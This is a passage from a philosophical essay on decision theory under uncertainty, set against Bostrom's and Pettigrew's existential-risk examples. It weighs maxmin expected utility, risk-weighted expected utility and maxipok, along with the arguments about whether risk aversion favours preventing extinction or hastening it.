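EU(B) = q + 1000(1 − q).

Both figures fall as q rises, so each action does worst at the highest q the agent allows. A has the higher figure there only if q is more than 99.8 times 1 − q, which means q is above about 99 per cent.

| Highest q admitted | Lowest expected utility of A | Lowest expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891.2 | 990.0 | B |
| 50% | 451.1 | 500.5 | B |
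| 90% | 91.8 | 100.9 | B |
| 99% | 10.98 | 10.99 | B, barely |
| 99.5% | 6.5 | 6.0 | A |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | A |

Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires almost total ignorance about unpreventable doom, and nobody is that ignorant about vacuum decay. A physicist who worries about a hidden mistake in the calculations might raise the upper limit on its probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, but B would still win easily. Any such doubt was enough to make maximin recommend partying again.

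Sven Ove Hansson concluded in *The limits of precaution* (1997) that anyone who uses maximin as a precautionary principle has to exclude remote scenarios. With ranges, the agent can also include such a scenario and give its probability a low upper limit.

If the range stops below 99 per cent, B has the higher expected utility under every distribution in it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice "objectively rational", and reserves "subjectively rational" for choices that are better only when compared by their lowest expected utility. An agent with such a range can therefore reject the party without being pessimistic.

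The figure of 99 per cent depends on the 10 per cent share for the preventable threat. If that share were 1 per cent, the party would win once q could exceed roughly 90 per cent. But the agent may also be unsure of the share, which favours B. This uncertainty lowers A's lowest expected utility, because A does badly in S2, but it doesn't change B's, because B yields 1000 in both S2 and S4. If the share could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent, A would win only if q could exceed 99.9 per cent.

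### Safeguards that might not work

So far B has been certain to avert the threat in S2, but a real safeguard might fail, like the rocket that misses its asteroid. Suppose that B has somewhere between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance of averting the threat. At the lower figure, B's payoff in S2 averages about 201 instead of 1000. With the original 10 per cent share, A then wins only if q could be above about 95 per cent. The possibility of failure makes B less valuable here, whereas under maximin it makes B worthless.

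The result is different if nobody can rule out that the safeguard has no effect. The lowest chance of success is then zero, so under the worst admissible distribution B has its drawbacks and none of its benefits, and the party wins even if unpreventable doom is very unlikely. To avoid this, B must be guaranteed at least some minimum chance of averting the threat. That minimum is about 1 per cent if q is at most 1 per cent and we count the extra unit of enjoyment that the table leaves out of S4.

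That sounds like a low bar for a rocket, which engineers can test, but it may be a high one for a campaign or a treaty whose effect nobody can measure. In most cases, even a badly understood measure seems to have some chance of working. But saying so requires a judgment about what the measure achieves, and an agent who claims to be wholly ignorant isn't entitled to make one.

### When the future might be full of suffering

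If we restore the future of suffering (S3), A and B yield −1000 in that future, and C, which makes the suffering less severe, yields −400. Maximin selected C, but under maxmin expected utility the choice between B and C depends on which probabilities the agent admits.

Suppose that S1 has a probability of exactly 1 per cent, that S2 and S3 each have a range, and that S4 takes whatever is left. B does worst when S3 is as likely as its range allows, while C does worst when both S2 and S3 are. If h₂ and h₃ are the upper limits for S2 and S3, and both can hold at once, then

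lowest EU(C) − lowest EU(B) = 600h₃ − 999h₂.

This is the earlier formula for expected utility with upper limits in place of single probabilities. An agent who thinks that a preventable threat has a probability of at most 5 per cent, and a future of suffering at most 10 per cent, will choose C by a margin of about 10 units. If the limit for suffering is 8 per cent instead, the agent will choose B by about 2 units. The agent's best guess doesn't affect the choice, so someone who thinks the chance of a future of suffering is probably 1 per cent, but can't rule out 10, still chooses C.

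Here the agent's pessimism does affect the choice, since neither action is better under every distribution. If S3 were impossible, for example, B would be better. An agent would choose B if their upper limit for the probability of a future of suffering (S3) were no higher than their limit for a preventable extinction (S2). But that also depends on how bad the suffering is. If the payoffs in S3 were ten times worse, the agent would choose C whenever the upper limit for S3 was more than about a sixth of the limit for S2.

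The rule also gives some protection against maximin's most disturbing recommendation, a certain and painless end to humanity (D), which yields zero in every state. With an upper limit of 5 per cent for S2, C's lowest expected utility stays above zero unless a future of suffering could have a probability of about 67 per cent or more. A remote possibility of suffering is therefore no longer enough to favour D. If the suffering were ten times worse, however, this threshold would fall to about 19 per cent, and for suffering on a cosmic scale it could be very low. An agent who used a single probability would face the same difficulty, so it comes more from the payoffs than from the rule's pessimism.

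### Two reasons to look at the worst case

Someone might give the worst case extra weight because they don't know the probabilities, or because they care more about bad outcomes whatever the probabilities are. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls the first ambiguity aversion and the second risk avoidance in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). An ambiguity-averse agent who can't assign exact probabilities decides as if the probabilities were unfavourable, as maxmin expected utility requires. Risk avoidance applies even when the probabilities are known. Buchak's theory of it, risk-weighted expected utility, gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

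Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance can each support paying exclusive attention to the worst case, or merely more attention than usual. Their implications differ as people learn more. If astronomers established that an asteroid had exactly a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, ambiguity aversion would no longer provide any reason for extra caution, but risk avoidance still would. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. The asteroid example lends some support to this view, since few people who favoured precautions would relax them on hearing that the estimate of 10 per cent was now exact.

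The two attitudes can even favour opposite uses of money. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) compares a programme that reliably does a little good, such as distributing malaria nets, with "existential insurance", which slightly lowers the chance of something terrible, such as nuclear war. In Buchak's example, the terrible event has a utility of −100, ordinary life has a utility of 0, and the insurance cuts the probability of the event by one percentage point. Each programme adds one unit of expected utility, but a risk-avoidant donor prefers the insurance because it makes the worst outcome less likely.

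But suppose that nobody knows how well the insurance works, and the reduction could be anywhere from half a point to one and a half points. The insurance's lowest expected benefit is half a unit, against one unit for the reliable programme, so an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the nets. A donor with both attitudes could go either way, depending on which is stronger. This is a milder form of the problem with unproven safeguards, because uncertainty about how well a remedy works counts against it, even when uncertainty about the danger can count in favour of prevention.

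Buchak notes in a footnote that if risk avoidance is so extreme that it amounts to maximin, a programme that adds one unit in every state, including the terrible one, ranks above insurance that leaves the terrible event possible. She sums up this reasoning, which is the same as in Bostrom's party example, as "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!"

### Who sets the range?

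A critic may object that the range is as arbitrary as the single probability it replaces. If an agent can't justify putting the chance of doom at 3 per cent, how can they justify an upper limit of 7 per cent instead of 8? The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (2020) that the worries about arbitrariness that were meant to motivate imprecise degrees of belief when evidence is vague apply to those beliefs too.

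Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't answer this objection. It shows that an agent with certain preferences acts as if they had a set of distributions, and an observer could work out the set from enough of the agent's choices. But a government that hasn't yet decided what to do about extinction needs to know which set to use, and it can't learn that from the theorem.

Manski offers a more practical answer, which is to derive the range from data and credible assumptions. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people answer a survey and 60 of them report an illness. Without any assumption about the 20 who didn't answer, the share of the 100 with the illness must be between 60 and 80 per cent. Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski points out that stronger assumptions make the answer more precise but can lose wide agreement, because people may have good reason to dispute the result.

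This method is hard to apply to extinction because nobody has a sample of civilisations to survey. For some natural dangers, a long record and well-tested physics support a low upper limit on the probability. For a new technology, the assumptions that everyone accepts may hardly narrow the range. The agent could consult experts and admit every estimate they give, but then one extreme pessimist could determine the choice, however many moderate experts disagreed.

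A defender can fairly say that small errors in the range usually do little harm. Near 99 per cent, where the choice changes from B to A, the lowest expected utilities differ by only a hundredth of a unit. Some arbitrariness remains, but it matters less than for a plausibility threshold. It matters most for the choice between B and C, where the limit for S3 is important and there is little evidence for it.

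### Choices over time

The most technical objection is that people who use ranges make inconsistent choices over time. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argued from a series of bets that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. Two bets on urn B illustrate the worry. The first wins $60 if the ball is black and loses $40 if it is red. The second, offered a little later on the same ball, wins $60 if it is red and loses $40 if it is black. Anyone who takes both gains $20 for certain. If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, each bet has a lowest expected payoff of −$10, so an agent who considers them separately turns down both and misses out on the sure $20.

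This version has an easy solution. An agent who already holds the first bet should accept the second, because the two together guarantee a gain. An agent who knows from the start that both will be offered should accept the first for the same reason.

New information causes more trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the usual way to learn with a set of distributions is to update each one separately on the evidence. Sometimes this widens the range, which is called dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, draws a ball from urn B, and hides both. You can have $100 if the coin landed heads, or $40 for certain. The chance of heads is exactly one half, so the bet is worth $50 and you prefer it.

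Before you choose, your friend offers to tell you whether the results "match" (heads and black, or tails and red). The chance of heads is then the share of black balls in the urn if they match, and the share of red balls if they don't. You know nothing about either share, so whichever answer you hear, the lowest expected payoff of the bet falls from $50 to zero and you take the $40. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay your friend almost $10 to keep quiet.

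Paying to avoid free information looks irrational, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele call that view compelling in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Troffaes mentions that Teddy Seidenfeld also used sequential decisions to argue against maxmin expected utility. One reply is that you should choose a whole plan at the start, such as taking the bet whatever your friend says, and keep to it. The plan is worth $50, so the information does no harm. But you have to keep to it at a point when applying your rule again would lead you to take the $40.

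Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, holds that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, roughly choices that hold up across the admissible probabilities, and not at avoiding ambiguity as such. He thinks such choices may legitimately break standard consistency conditions, because what counts as robust depends on the context. This makes some inconsistency easier to accept, but it hardly makes paying to avoid information attractive. Committing to a plan is also harder for choices about human survival than for one person with a coin. A generation can adopt a plan for the next two centuries, but it can't make later generations follow it. A generation that feared dilation might also have a reason to avoid research into the dangers it faces.

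### Is the rule still too cautious?

Maxmin expected utility is less cautious than maximin but may still be too cautious. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent, and the agent has six options.

| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
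| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 |

The rule selects option 5, which pays the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. But option 5 does not have the highest expected gain at any probability of heads in the range. Option 2 is best if the probability is below 40 per cent, option 3 if it is between 40 per cent and two thirds, and option 1 if it is higher. The agent therefore knows that some other option has a higher expected gain, but not which one.

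Whether this is a mistake depends on what the agent wants. Someone who needs a reliable income might sensibly take option 5. Someone who objects to it can follow Stewart's order, which discards options 4, 5 and 6 because they are never best. Of the remaining three, option 3 has the highest minimum. Its guarantee is slightly worse than option 5's, 2.28 instead of 2.35, but the agent gains more on average if the coin is close to fair.

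Another way to soften the rule is to give some weight to the best case. Buchak describes a rule called α-maximin, in which an action's value is a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities, with weight α on the highest. Maxmin expected utility is the case where α is zero. In the choice between A and B, if q could be anything from zero to one, the expected utility of A runs from 2 to 900.2 and that of B from 1 to 1000. B has the higher value if α exceeds about 1 per cent. So even an agent who knows nothing about the chance of unpreventable doom will choose to reduce extinction risk, unless they give almost no weight to the highest expected utility.

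## Does milder risk aversion also count against preserving humanity?

Under some assumptions, it does. An agent who weights bad outcomes only moderately above their probabilities will still reject Bostrom's party, but may prefer hastening extinction to preventing it, because survival could lead to a future of suffering. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reached this result in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (*The Monist*, 2024). It holds only if a very happy future is extremely unlikely and there is a way to hasten extinction that doesn't make a miserable future more likely.

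### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lies between expected utility and maximin. The agent lists an action's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. In the form that Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses, the agent counts the worst utility in full and then adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r:

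REU(a) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here Pᵢ is the probability that action a yields at least uᵢ. The risk function r rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent has a function such as r(p) = p², which gives an improvement with probability 1/2 a weight of only 1/4.

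Pettigrew's example is a donor called Sheila, who can either ensure that 49 extra people live happy lives after her death or take a gamble with equal chances of 100 such lives and none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, at 50 lives, but preferring the certain 49 doesn't seem irrational. If r(p) = pᵏ, the gamble is worth 100 × 0.5ᵏ lives to her, which is about 35 if k is 1.5, 25 if k is 2, and about 0.1 if k is 10. She prefers the certain 49 whenever k is above about 1.03.

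According to Mogensen, Buchak suggests that a risk-averse person can reasonably care about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. A ratio of five corresponds to a k of about 2.6, at which Sheila's gamble is worth only 17 lives.

Maximin is the limit of this theory as risk aversion grows. If the worst outcome has any probability, every improvement on it has a probability below one, so pᵏ shrinks towards zero as k increases, leaving only u₁.

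Reasonable risk aversion is much too mild to justify Bostrom's party. In the earlier example, the party maximised expected utility only if the probability of unpreventable doom was above about 99 per cent. At Buchak's limit, with the same 10 per cent share for the preventable threat, the threshold is about 88 per cent. Choosing the party gives up so many chances of improvement that only an agent close to maximin would find it attractive.

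### Pettigrew's model

Risk aversion matters more when the future could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew imagines a donor with a large sum of money. The donor can leave it unspent, give it to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction and improve future lives, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity within the century.

Pettigrew considers four possible futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. The middling future covers everything from a long but mediocre history to a shorter and happier one. In the third future, humanity goes extinct within a century. In the long miserable future, the population is as large and lasts as long as in the happy one, but nearly everyone suffers constantly, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. One unit of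 utility is a year of life at the happiest level, and Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

| Future | Utility | Probability if money is unspent | With the Happy Future Fund | With the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 0.00001 | 0.0000100001 | 0.0000099999 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 0.9899899 | 0.9899999 | 0.9899799 |
| Extinction | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 0.01001 |
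| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.000000100001 | 0.000000099999 |

Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use 10⁻⁵.) The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction, so it makes every kind of survival slightly more likely, including the miserable future.

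Pettigrew concedes to longtermists that the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Longtermists usually defend this claim by pointing to the great rise in human well-being over the past thousand years.

### Why the ranking reverses

The next table, which is not in Pettigrew's article, breaks down what the Happy Future Fund adds, in millions of units, compared with leaving the money unspent. The right-hand column uses a k of 1.6, the level of risk aversion he uses as an illustration.

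| Source of the change | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | +1,010 | +1.6 |
| Middling future | +1 | +1.6 |
| Long miserable future | −10 | −16.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −13.0 |

The change in the extinction outcome is too small to show. Expected utility favours the fund by about a billion years of extremely happy life. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add around 7,000 years of life. With risk aversion, the fund does harm, and the Quiet End Foundation does a roughly equal amount of good.

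The reversal comes mostly from the long happy future, whose contribution falls by a factor of more than 600, while the weight on misery rises by a factor of only 1.6. The happy future is the best outcome and has a probability of only 10⁻⁵, so its weight is 10⁻⁵ raised to the power of 1.6, or one in 100 million.

The point at which the ranking changes is easy to find. Write h for the probability of the long happy future and m for that of the long miserable one. When m is small and the middling future contributes little, the fund is better than doing nothing only if

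hᵏ > m.

With Pettigrew's figures, 10⁻⁵ᵏ must exceed 10⁻⁷, so k must be below 1.4. Including the middling future moves the boundary to about 1.41. This agrees with Pettigrew's finding that the Quiet End Foundation comes first when k is 1.5 or more. At the boundary, Sheila would accept about 38 lives for certain in place of an even chance of 100, so the reversal requires only moderate risk aversion.

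Pettigrew sets out the argument in four premises in a 2022 preprint of the article:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of your own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. You should use your own probabilities and attitude to risk, if they are reasonable, but take your utilities from morality.
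4. For someone moderately risk-averse, giving to the Quiet End Foundation then comes out best.

He doesn't tell anyone to give to such a foundation. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong but can't say where the argument fails. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about the overall conclusion, and he stays agnostic on whether the argument refutes the moral theory behind it.

### Why this is not an argument from maximin

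Maximin ranks the Quiet End Foundation equally with the other two options, because all three leave the long miserable future possible and so have a lowest payoff of −10¹⁹. Leximin also ranks the three equally if the agent compares the four possible outcomes, since these are the same under each option. Maximin recommended ending humanity in the earlier example only because the method was certain to work, whereas the foundation raises the probability of extinction by one in 100,000.

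The foundation wins at every k above 1.41, while maximin, the limit as k grows, ranks the options equally. This is because the difference in value between the options shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. An extremely risk-averse agent first looks for the action with the best worst outcome. If several actions share the same worst outcome, the agent chooses the one that makes that outcome least likely. Pettigrew's argument depends entirely on this second step, which maximin omits.

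Someone who has no probabilities therefore can't use Pettigrew's argument. It is also harder to dismiss than Bostrom's example on the grounds that maximin ignores how likely things are, because Pettigrew's agent takes account of every probability in the table.

### How likely is a very good future?

Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the probability of extinction, including Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century, and that it still holds under large changes in how much the charities achieve. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't strengthen the case for the Happy Future Fund either, because a long miserable future could contain more of them too.

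Art, science and other achievements could make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. If they multiplied the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5, the fund would win at a k of 1.5. At 1.6, the published article puts the required factor at around 8.5. (Working the factors out from his utilities and probabilities, with the middling future included, gives slightly higher figures, about 2.9 and 9.)

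The probability of the long happy future matters much more than these tests suggest. Pettigrew sets it at one in 100,000 without giving evidence. Suppose we raise it and keep the miserable future a hundredth as likely. The following table gives the probability above which the Happy Future Fund wins, based on the condition that hᵏ must exceed m.

| k | Certain lives worth as much as an even chance of 100 | Probability of a long happy future above which the fund wins |
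|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.6 | 33 | 1 in 2,150 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 in 100 |
| 2.6 | 17 | 1 in 18 |

Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a long happy future should therefore prefer the fund at any reasonable level of risk aversion, even though the miserable future would then have a probability of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times as high as in Pettigrew's model. So people who think a miserable future is relatively likely don't have to favour extinction, provided they also think a happy one is likely enough. The argument applies most strongly to people who think both extremes are very improbable.

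This also weakens what Pettigrew says about ranges of probability. He is right that if the foundation is better under every distribution an agent admits, the agent can prefer it without settling on a single distribution. But an agent who can't rule out a 10 per cent chance of a long happy future admits distributions under which the fund is better.

### Does risk aversion make extinction more important to prevent?

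Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They hold that risk aversion about welfare supports reducing existential risk, because extinction would leave total welfare much lower than it could have been. An agent who cares especially about avoiding bad outcomes therefore has an extra reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

The reasoning works well when survival is almost sure to be good. Suppose the only possible outcomes are extinction, with a probability of 1 per cent, and a good future. At a k of 1.6, a small reduction in the probability of extinction is worth about 1.6 times as much, relative to a certain benefit, as it is under expected utility. If that probability is one in six, the reduction is worth about 1.4 times as much. Extinction is the worst outcome here, so risk aversion gives it more weight, as Greaves and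 MacAskill expect.

In Pettigrew's model, however, preventing extinction mostly leads to a middling future, and nearly all the expected benefit comes from a remote chance of something far better. A risk-averse agent discounts that chance heavily. Even if we remove the long miserable future from the model, risk aversion cuts the fund's advantage by a factor of about 300, from about a billion units to 3.2 million. The fund still does far more good than saving a hundred children.

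The probability of the miserable future then determines whether the fund does good at all. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, expected utility favours the fund unless that probability is above about one in 100,000. At a k of 1.6, the limit falls to about one in 50 million. Pettigrew assumes one in 10 million, which is below the first limit but above the second. Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion holds only if very bad futures are so unlikely that extinction remains the main danger a cautious agent should avoid. It's difficult to see what evidence could distinguish a chance of one in 10 million from one in 50 million for the next billion years.

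Economists often represent risk aversion differently, by giving less weight to each extra unit of welfare as the total rises. The agent then maximises the expected value of this adjusted welfare. The adjustment makes extinction look worse relative to a good future, but it makes a miserable future look worse still. In Pettigrew's model, the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Leaving aside the middling future, the adjustment would therefore reverse his ranking only if falling from extinction to misery mattered more than a hundred times as much as rising from extinction to happiness.

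A donor might also be averse to the risk that their own donation achieves nothing. That would count against most work on existential risk, since any one donation will probably make no difference to whether humanity survives. But it would count against the Quiet End Foundation for the same reason, and it seems a strange concern for someone trying to make the world as good as possible.

### Reducing misery without hastening extinction

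Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the same issue of *The Monist*, accept for the sake of argument that avoiding a long miserable future might be the most important aim, but they deny that this would favour working for extinction. People could instead work directly against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty.

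Their argument doesn't depend on how risk-averse the agent is. Suppose two programmes each reduce the probability of the miserable future by the same amount. One moves that probability to extinction, while the other moves it to the middling or happy future. Both of those futures are better than extinction, so everyone should prefer the second programme. It is also more likely to help people alive now.

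A supporter of the Quiet End Foundation could reply that direct work is less effective, because totalitarianism might return after people had defeated it, whereas extinction would prevent it for good. But in Pettigrew's model, the foundation makes extinction one in 100,000 more likely, which lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. To match that, direct work would have to reduce the danger by about one part in 100,000, which doesn't sound hard for a charity with the same budget.

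Pettigrew considered a related case in which both charities spend some of their money on making the future better if humanity survives. In his calculation, this roughly doubles the probability of the long happy future and divides that of the miserable one by n. When k is 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly overtakes the foundation as n rises. When k is 1.7, n must be nearly 5, and when k is 2, even an n of 9 isn't enough. This shows that modest improvements may not give a very risk-averse donor enough reason to fund work against extinction, but it doesn't answer Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, who would have the donor leave the risk of extinction alone and spend everything on reducing misery.

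Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that realistic attempts to hasten extinction would make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to take part, and many people want children. Even Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, doesn't expect it to succeed. The remaining methods are violent or reckless, such as burning fossil fuels to cause a climate catastrophe, building weapons for a future war between great powers, or rushing to build advanced AI that might kill everyone. If these methods failed, the survivors could live in a hotter or more divided world, or under the control of AI systems.

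Pettigrew's own numbers make this objection very strong. The foundation's benefit disappears if its work is even one ten-millionth as likely to cause the long miserable future as to cause extinction, and no plausible method of ending humanity is close to that safe. Pettigrew avoids the problem by stipulating that the foundation works for a peaceful and painless end. We may still learn something about decision theory from his model, but it gives very little support to any action that somebody could take.

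Kowalczyk and Venkatesh assume that people can directly reduce the probability of a miserable future, and that a failed attempt to cause extinction would raise it. They don't give a number for that probability, and both assumptions seem more secure than Pettigrew's estimate of one in 10 million.

### Two planets

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that risk-weighted expected utility does undermine one common reason for delaying extinction. Even someone who thought civilisation was too dangerous to continue might want humanity to survive long enough to prevent the same danger elsewhere.

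In their example, there is a 30 per cent chance that our planet and one nearby will both become dystopias, and a 70 per cent chance that both will become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100, and an extinct planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2 for a single planet, so a risk-averse agent would prefer both to be extinct. Humanity can end itself now and leave the other planet facing the gamble. Or it can wait for a technology that has an even chance of working and would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet before ending itself.

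Waiting seems clearly better for such an agent, but the theory ranks it lower. Ending humanity now has a risk-weighted value of −2, because the other planet still faces the gamble. Waiting leads to a dystopia there with a probability of 15 per cent, two extinct planets with a probability of 50 per cent, and a utopia there with a probability of 35 per cent. Its value is

−100 × (1 − 0.85²) + 100 × 0.35² = −15.5.

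Waiting halves the probabilities of both the utopia and the dystopia, but the utopia's weight falls by more than half, from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the dystopia's falls by less than half, from 0.51 to about 0.28. The agent therefore refuses a chance to replace the gamble with an outcome they prefer.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is enough reason to reject Buchak's theory. It is at least a reason to be suspicious when the theory's recommendations about extinction depend on small shifts between extreme outcomes. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering would wait, since waiting halves the probability of a dystopia on the other planet.

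### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the conclusion applies only to risk-averse donors, but Pettigrew also argues that even a donor who is indifferent to risk should favour the Quiet End Foundation. His example in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* is the organiser of an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic, who can pay for better air filters or better food. The organiser would take the risk and buy the food, but most guests would want the filters. Pettigrew thinks the organiser should buy the filters, because people who make risky choices for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, so a choice that affects all future generations should be cautious too.

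Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should matter in this way. They discuss a similar case, in which the leader of a roped group of hikers must decide whether to continue in bad weather. The leader should turn back if some of the group would want to, but a simpler explanation for this is that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why there is nothing wrong with giving a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the friend might be risk-averse.

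They also show that respecting everyone's attitude can conflict with impartiality. Suppose, for illustration, that a small benefit is worth 1 and a large one 10, and that two people, Ann and Bob, both have the risk function r(p) = p². A government can choose between two policies.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | Small | Small | Small |
| First policy: Bob | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
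| Second policy: Ann | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Second policy: Bob | Small | Small | Nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy, which gives her a certain benefit worth 1 instead of a gamble worth about 0.98. Bob prefers it too, because a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit is worth 0.001 to him, while a 2 per cent chance of the small one is worth only 0.0004. But in every column the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who receives them, so an impartial government would have no reason to prefer either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's attitudes to risk probably don't reflect their best interest, which removes one reason for a donor to adopt those attitudes.

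Choices about the far future raise a further problem, because they affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk those people will have. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up timid. Or you can wait until your thirties and have a different child, who is sure to be fairly satisfied but will grow up loving risk. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child you end up having, since the timid child's attitude implies that you should have waited and the bold child's implies that you should have taken the gamble.

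Judging each choice by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if you made it can favor a choice that is worse however things turn out. Suppose a child would face the same gamble wherever you lived, but would grow up timid in a quiet suburb or bold in the city. The gamble looks better to the bold child, so this approach favors the city, even if every possible life there would be slightly worse.

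Mogensen objects to the way Pettigrew combines people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a shared risk function to the totals. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes would instead require working out how good the gamble is for each person, given their own attitude, and then combining the results. In a case like Ann and Bob's, Pettigrew's method ranks the policies equally, although both people prefer the same one.

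Pettigrew replied that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, since morality determines the utilities. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, because a donor who ignores a preference that Ann and Bob share can hardly claim to respect them. I think Mogensen is right, but his own method can't guide choices about extinction either. A gamble has no risk-weighted value for someone who might never exist, because that person has no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist. Nearly everyone in Pettigrew's long futures might never exist, so respect for their attitudes gives a risk-neutral donor no clear reason to become cautious on their behalf.

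## How does maxipok compare with maximin when probabilities are unknown?

In the earlier table of three actions and four states, maxipok selects reducing extinction risk without using probabilities, because that action leads to an OK outcome in every state where the other actions do, and in one more. Safeguards against different threats can seldom be ranked this way. When they can't, an agent who knows only ranges of probability needs a second rule to choose between them, and the obvious candidate is a form of worst-case reasoning. Critics of maxipok have focused on its disregard for differences among catastrophes and among OK outcomes.

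### The case from the size of the future

Bostrom builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

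The 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate are all lives on Earth. For biological humans spread across the reachable universe, he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life. If most future minds ran on computers, the bound would be 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose this last figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would still be worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (Bostrom's text gives the equivalent of 10²⁰, but his figures multiply to 10³⁰.)

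This argument can hold even when the probabilities are very uncertain. Suppose nobody knows whether a programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten billion or by one in a thousand. On the cautious estimate, it is worth between a million and ten trillion lives, so it beats most other uses of the money at either end of the range. But if the programme might do nothing or do harm, the bottom of the range is zero or worse however large the future might be, as with the unproven safeguards discussed earlier. The size of the future also doesn't help to choose between two programmes that both reduce existential risk, because it multiplies the value of each by the same number.

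Bostrom is less confident in maxipok than in the numbers, and calls it a rule of thumb "at best". His practical reason for adopting it is that unrestricted altruism is scarce, so people shouldn't waste it on projects that do little good.

### Four rules on the full table

Under maxipok, reducing extinction risk (B) scores p₂ higher than consuming now (A) or making a future of suffering less severe (C), where p₂ is the probability of the preventable threat (S2). Even with a one-in-fifty chance of averting the threat, B would still score p₂/50 higher. The following table compares maxipok with three other rules, where p₄ is the probability of the secure future (S4).

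| Rule | A | B | C | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest payoff) | −1000 | −1000 | −400 | C |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 998 | 600 | 999 | B |
| Maxipok (probability of an OK outcome) | p₄ | p₂ + p₄ | p₄ | B |
| Expected utility | depends on the probabilities | depends on the probabilities | depends on the probabilities | C over B if S3 is more than about 1.67 times as probable as S2 |

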